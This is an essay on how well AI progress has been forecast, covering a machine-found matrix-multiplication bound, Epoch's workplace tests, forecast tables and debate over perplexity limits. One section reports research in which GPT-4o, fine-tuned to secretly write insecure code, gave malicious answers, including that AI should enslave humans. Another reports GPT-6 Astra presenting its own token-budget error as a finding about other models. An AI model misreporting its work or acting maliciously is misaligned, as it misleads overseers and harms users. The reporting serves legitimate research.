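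The new argument is a proof by contradiction. It assumes that some method beats 9/4, then uses that method to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The proof also shows that such networks cannot shrink below a certain size. Repeated shrinking would eventually break that limit, so the assumed method cannot exist.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was 2. He had doubted it, but only because he saw no strong argument either way. When ω was proved to be greater than 2, the existence of a proof surprised him more than the value did, because he had not expected a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

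The Lean proof establishes the exponent for every field, meaning every number system in which ordinary algebra works, but it covers only methods that use addition, subtraction and multiplication. It does not cover division, which the manuscript also allows, or the manuscript's exact bound for each size of matrix. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the proof-checking site Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the proof, about 258,000 lines of code, and that two separate checking programs accepted it. The proof relied only on Lean's standard axioms.

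Experts had also been wrong about a famous geometry question, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For decades mathematicians widely believed that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement. A model at OpenAI found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. No grid has that many when *n* is large. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

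### A result that nobody had asked for

The matrix manuscript also contained a result that OpenAI had not pointed out. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the proof, according to a *New Scientist* report summarized in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026).

It concerns circuits built from simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit that checks whether all the items in a list are different needs a number of gates that grows faster than the list's length, by a factor of some power of the length's logarithm. For comparable problems, researchers had proved only that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the input, and they had been trying to prove a stronger result since the 1970s.

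OpenAI's Lean proof covered the networks used in the matrix argument but not ordinary circuits. Zamir said closing the gap would take only a little more mathematics, and Go Check Yourself has since closed it in Lean. The proof does not give a value for the power of the logarithm.

OpenAI published the complete proof, apparently without realizing what was in it, which is a different kind of surprise from a jump on a benchmark. Zamir called the manuscript "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said that researchers do not yet understand how the model arrived at the bound. In his view, the model did what it was asked to do and missed the importance of something it had proved on the way.

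### What these results say about training

OpenAI has said little about how it trained the model behind these results. Faisal describes it only as an unnamed internal model. Lean would be an excellent source of rewards, since it can check long proofs that no one has written before. But it is not publicly known how much of the model's ability came from such rewards, pretraining or the computation it used on each problem.

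The results therefore can't establish whether reinforcement learning creates abilities. They do show that training the base model on human-written data did not limit the finished system to what people already knew. The proof of 9/4 may be a rearrangement of known steps, as most human proofs are.

They also show how useful a reliable check is. Solving 9% of problems is remarkable when a computer can confirm many of the solutions and mathematicians can ignore the failures. The same success rate would be of little use if no one could tell which answers were right.

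### Uneven ability

In the same month as the proof of 9/4, Epoch AI published a test of six leading models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. People graded the work against a list of requirements. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of them on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

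A model can meet 82% of the requirements and still fail at most whole jobs. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. A model can therefore improve steadily at the parts of a job and remain unable to do the whole job for a long time, just as all-or-nothing scoring can hide progress on a benchmark.

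An earlier round of the test, in October, covered 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The kinds of failure also matter. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own experiment. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

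In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. This pattern is consistent with the idea that training on checked answers mainly improves work that a program can check. The evidence is only suggestive, because clearly defined tasks may be easier for other reasons. Results differ even among subjects with good checks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on Epoch's software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

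The test also covers a few tasks at one organization, and its standard is demanding. Even so, Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports similar results from less formal trials. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. The model researched the course, wrote a section on each of its 35 major works and built a website, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model's explanations of the rhythm and wording of poems also did not take into account what Auden himself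 had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

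## Forecasts and what happened, 2021 to 2026

Dated numerical forecasts can settle some arguments about whether a surprising result was impossible to predict or obvious all along.

| Question | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 | Hypermind contest, August 2021 | 13% | 50% |
| Best score on the MMLU exam questions in June 2022 | Same contest | 57% | 68% |
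| Accuracy on small images altered to fool a network, June 2022 | Same contest | 70% | 67% |
| Chance that AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (AI experts) | It did, in July 2025 |
| When AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems | Forecasting Research Institute, winter 2024–25 | After 2030 | April 2025 |
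| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, January 2025 | About $16 billion | About $30 billion |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in mid-2025 | *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| When deep learning does better than radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Within 5 years, perhaps 10 | Radiologists were still in short supply in 2025 |
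| Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million | None; a small pilot began in June 2025 |

Some forecasts are famous because they failed, so a list like this makes forecasting look worse than it is. Contests and surveys are fairer evidence because their organizers choose the questions beforehand and publish the forecasts whether or not they prove accurate.

### The MATH contest

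In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest through the forecasting company Hypermind, with prize money for accuracy. One question was about MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by their optimism, and was not sure that his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

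In the last days of June 2022, Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%. The forecast for 2025 had nearly come true three years early.

Minerva was PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Part of its 50.3% score came from elicitation, since it wrote out its reasoning and was graded on its most common answer among many attempts. With a single attempt at each problem it scored 33.6%, still more than two and a half times the forecast.

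The developers of MATH had made a much worse prediction. They extended the trend in model size and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. Minerva had 5.4 × 10¹¹. Their estimate may have been reasonable for the methods of early 2021, but they assumed the methods would not change.

Progress on altered images, by contrast, was slower than the contest's forecasters expected. They also came close on a fourth question, about recognizing actions in videos (73.0% forecast, 75.3% actual). They were badly wrong on the two language benchmarks, where methods were changing fastest.

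### The Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting events such as elections and wars) and 80 experts on various risks to humanity. The typical superforecaster expected AI to reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical AI expert expected it in 2030. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

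Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 such questions, so one miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. But the tournament had three other questions about AI benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. Across all four, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%. The four misses are correlated, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all of them.

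Christiano and Yudkowsky had also estimated the probability that an AI would win an Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put it at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Yudkowsky's estimate proved closer, though it doesn't mean he expected the gold.

### Shorter forecasts

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. In a January 2025 survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, more than 400 people predicted the state of AI at the end of the year. Their median forecasts for benchmark scores were mostly close. These were known tests on which models already scored above zero, so the respondents could extend a trend. But they underestimated revenue by almost half.

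Even short-range forecasts can be wrong if forecasters misjudge what existing models can do. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team. Few of the experts could have known how close existing models were, because the test was new.

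A trend can also change pace soon after someone measures it. In March 2025, METR published a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes METR's later update, which found a doubling about every three and a half months for recent models. Starting from one hour, the time horizon would reach about 6 hours after 18 months at the slower rate and about 35 hours at the faster one.

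METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. The faster rate proved the better forecast, but it was based on six data points, so few readers would have had good reason to prefer it.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. That year, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

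His forecast made one claim about what networks would be able to do and another about radiologists' jobs. Networks did match radiologists on some narrow tasks, but many were less accurate at hospitals whose data they had not been trained on. One study found that radiologists spend only about 36% of their time reading images. The rest includes talking to other doctors and supervising scans, which a better image classifier does not do.

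Musk's forecast failed in a similar way. Cars could drive themselves on many roads in 2019, but a driverless taxi also has to handle rare situations, and average performance over ordinary miles is weak evidence of how well it will do so.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, also predicted faster progress on benchmarks than occurred. In February 2026 its authors compared their predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65% as fast as they predicted.

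In these examples, forecasts of test scores were more often too low than too high, while forecasts of machines taking over whole jobs were too high. That fits the finding that a model can do most parts of each task well and still fail at nearly every task as a whole. The examples are few, though, and people remember Hinton's and Musk's predictions partly because they were so wrong.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

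Developers also need to predict how a model will behave, but fewer forecasts of this kind are on record. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published a result they had found by accident while working on another project. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. It was natural to expect that the model would write insecure code and otherwise behave much as before.

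Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Experts surveyed before the results came out did not anticipate them.

Training on secure code did not produce malicious answers. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not the cause, and the deciding factor seems to have been that the assistant was deceiving someone.

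Later that year, researchers at OpenAI found features inside GPT-4o that corresponded to malicious characters in its training text. Training on insecure code strengthened these features. Directly strengthening them made a normal model malicious, and training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed the damage. The result makes sense because a network represents similar things in similar ways, so a little training in deceiving programmers can affect everything else it associates with bad intentions.

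But that explanation came after the result, and someone could have argued just as convincingly that the training would affect only code, since most fine-tuning on a narrow task has narrow effects. Even after the training, most of the model's answers were normal, and an open Qwen model trained on the same data showed a weaker effect.

### OpenAI's loss record

Loss had been the most predictable quantity in the field. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of the base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. Raising *e* to minus the loss gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model assigned to the token that came next:

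| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The change from a chatbot that often made mistakes in school mathematics to a model that settles open problems therefore came with a rise from 37% to 47%. Much of that change came from training after pretraining.

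Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, excluding the figure for its internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier pace, until about 2030, but takes about one year at the later pace.

Pachocki proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that companies would promise not to cross certain limits until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be.

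One reason to use loss as a measure is that models can still improve on it. An exam stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, but no model is close to predicting every token. Each large fall in loss has also come with new abilities: fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then mathematical research.

People can draw up that list only after the fact, which is the point of Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the curve. The forecast range of 0.68 to 0.70 has the same limitation. If the 2026 pace continued, a developer at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months. The forecast therefore gives a level and roughly implies a date, but it doesn't specify which abilities would appear.

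### Whether the change of pace is real

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model would have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91. This difference is as large as two years of progress at the earlier pace. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some improvement before 2026, but it could explain the sudden fall afterwards only if the tokenizer had changed again.

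OpenAI also acknowledges that the amount of test data is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and points out that developers now train their models on more code. That training would make a model better at predicting OpenAI's code even if it had improved at nothing else. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

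Open models provide some evidence on this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures were strongly correlated. This weakens Ord's objection, but it can't rule out that OpenAI's recent training data suits OpenAI's own code particularly well.

If the change is real, it still needs an explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it can be explained with mostly public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied its accumulated ideas and used computing power it already had. gw thinks other explanations should have to do better than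 this one, but doesn't claim that it is definitely right.

The earlier figures fit this account well. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Losses may therefore have declined slowly and regularly before 2026 because OpenAI was hardly improving its pretraining, and in that case there was no reason to expect the slow decline to last. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures as proof that pretraining can still improve, but would like to see them plotted against training computation instead of date.

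That graph would also show whether a scaling law had failed. If a company suddenly triples its spending on computation, its models' loss can fall faster over time without departing from the law. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss accurately before training ended, and it may have done the same for its 2026 models. Outsiders who extended the trend by date would have been wrong, but OpenAI has not published its forecasts for those models, so the record does not show that it was wrong too.

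### Loss and capability changed pace at different times

Combined indexes of benchmark scores did not rise faster when loss began to fall faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that could explain this. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts one token at a time, so a model can get much better at this without an equal improvement in what it achieves with a long chain of thought.

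The indexes had sped up earlier, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links that change to three developments within a few months: models wrote out more reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and each answer used more computing power. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

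Even a change in the leading score can mislead people about the whole field. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist separated Epoch's index by company. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did only in late 2025. Whichever company was ahead determined the overall trend, so someone who saw both changes in the news might think that AI was progressing four times as fast as before, when the data show one doubling that reached Anthropic later. However, the data for each company are sparse, and the two changes may have had different causes.

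### Kaplan's objections

In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes. Loss leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Developers can change the number by adjusting their training or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

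Kaplan's figures for the first problem include these OpenAI models, scored on a combined capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

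The table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came before OpenAI trained its general models to reason at length, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss can therefore be a good guide for comparing models that had similar training after pretraining, but a poor one otherwise.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of the second problem, a very capable model that its developer has trained never to write the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any token that contains a Z, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so by this measure it would be the worst model in the world. An auditor would notice that trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also expect companies to go on discovering better training methods while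 a limit is in force, and to use them all at once if it were lifted. They still support the proposal, because they want AI progress to slow down and think a flawed standard could be improved.

Pachocki acknowledges several difficulties, including that nobody knows how low the loss on a given text can go. If a perfect predictor of OpenAI's code would have a loss of 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the loss that training could remove, but if it would have a loss of 0.3, the fall removed only about a quarter.

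### Progress at the same perplexity

Ivanov's study estimated how much open models improve without any change in perplexity. It covered 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights, and fitted

score = a + b × L + c × t

Here the score is on Epoch's capability index, *L* is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and *t* is the finished model's release date. The constant *c* is the yearly improvement at a fixed perplexity, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

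For example, if two open models have equally good base models and one comes out a year later, the later one should score about 7 points higher, probably because of better post-training. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed with the kind of text used to measure perplexity.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' private models, which is far from certain. The effect could be smaller if companies moved their researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or larger if reinforcement learning soon stalls without better base models. Larsen and colleagues consider it an open question whether reinforcement learning will stall in this way, but think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce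 a superhuman AI researcher.

### Which forecasts have worked

The most accurate forecasts have been developers' predictions of the loss of a single model they were training, such as OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. These forecasts work when the training method stays the same. Forecasting loss by date also requires predicting budgets and research breakthroughs, and the events of 2026 would have made such forecasts wrong.

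Scores on existing tests have been predictable about a year ahead, or over a several-fold increase in computation, once models do better than chance. Forecasts over longer periods have had large errors, usually because developers changed their methods. In the contest to forecast scores on the MATH test, models took less than ten months to reach a score that was forecast for three years later. Forecasts of an Olympiad gold were off by five and ten years. Forecasting methods that use hints may extend this range, but so far they have succeeded only on models that already existed.

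Forecasts of when AI will take over an occupation have been years too early, even from one of the people who understood the technology best. People measured a network's accuracy on images but had no comparable measure for the rest of a radiologist's job.

There are few forecasts of entirely new abilities or changes in conduct to judge. OpenAI's researchers correctly expected that GPT-3 would get better at learning from its prompt, but they did not know at which tasks. In the case of the insecure code, people made predictions beforehand but did not foresee the result. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 could provide another test if someone writes down which abilities to expect before a model reaches it.
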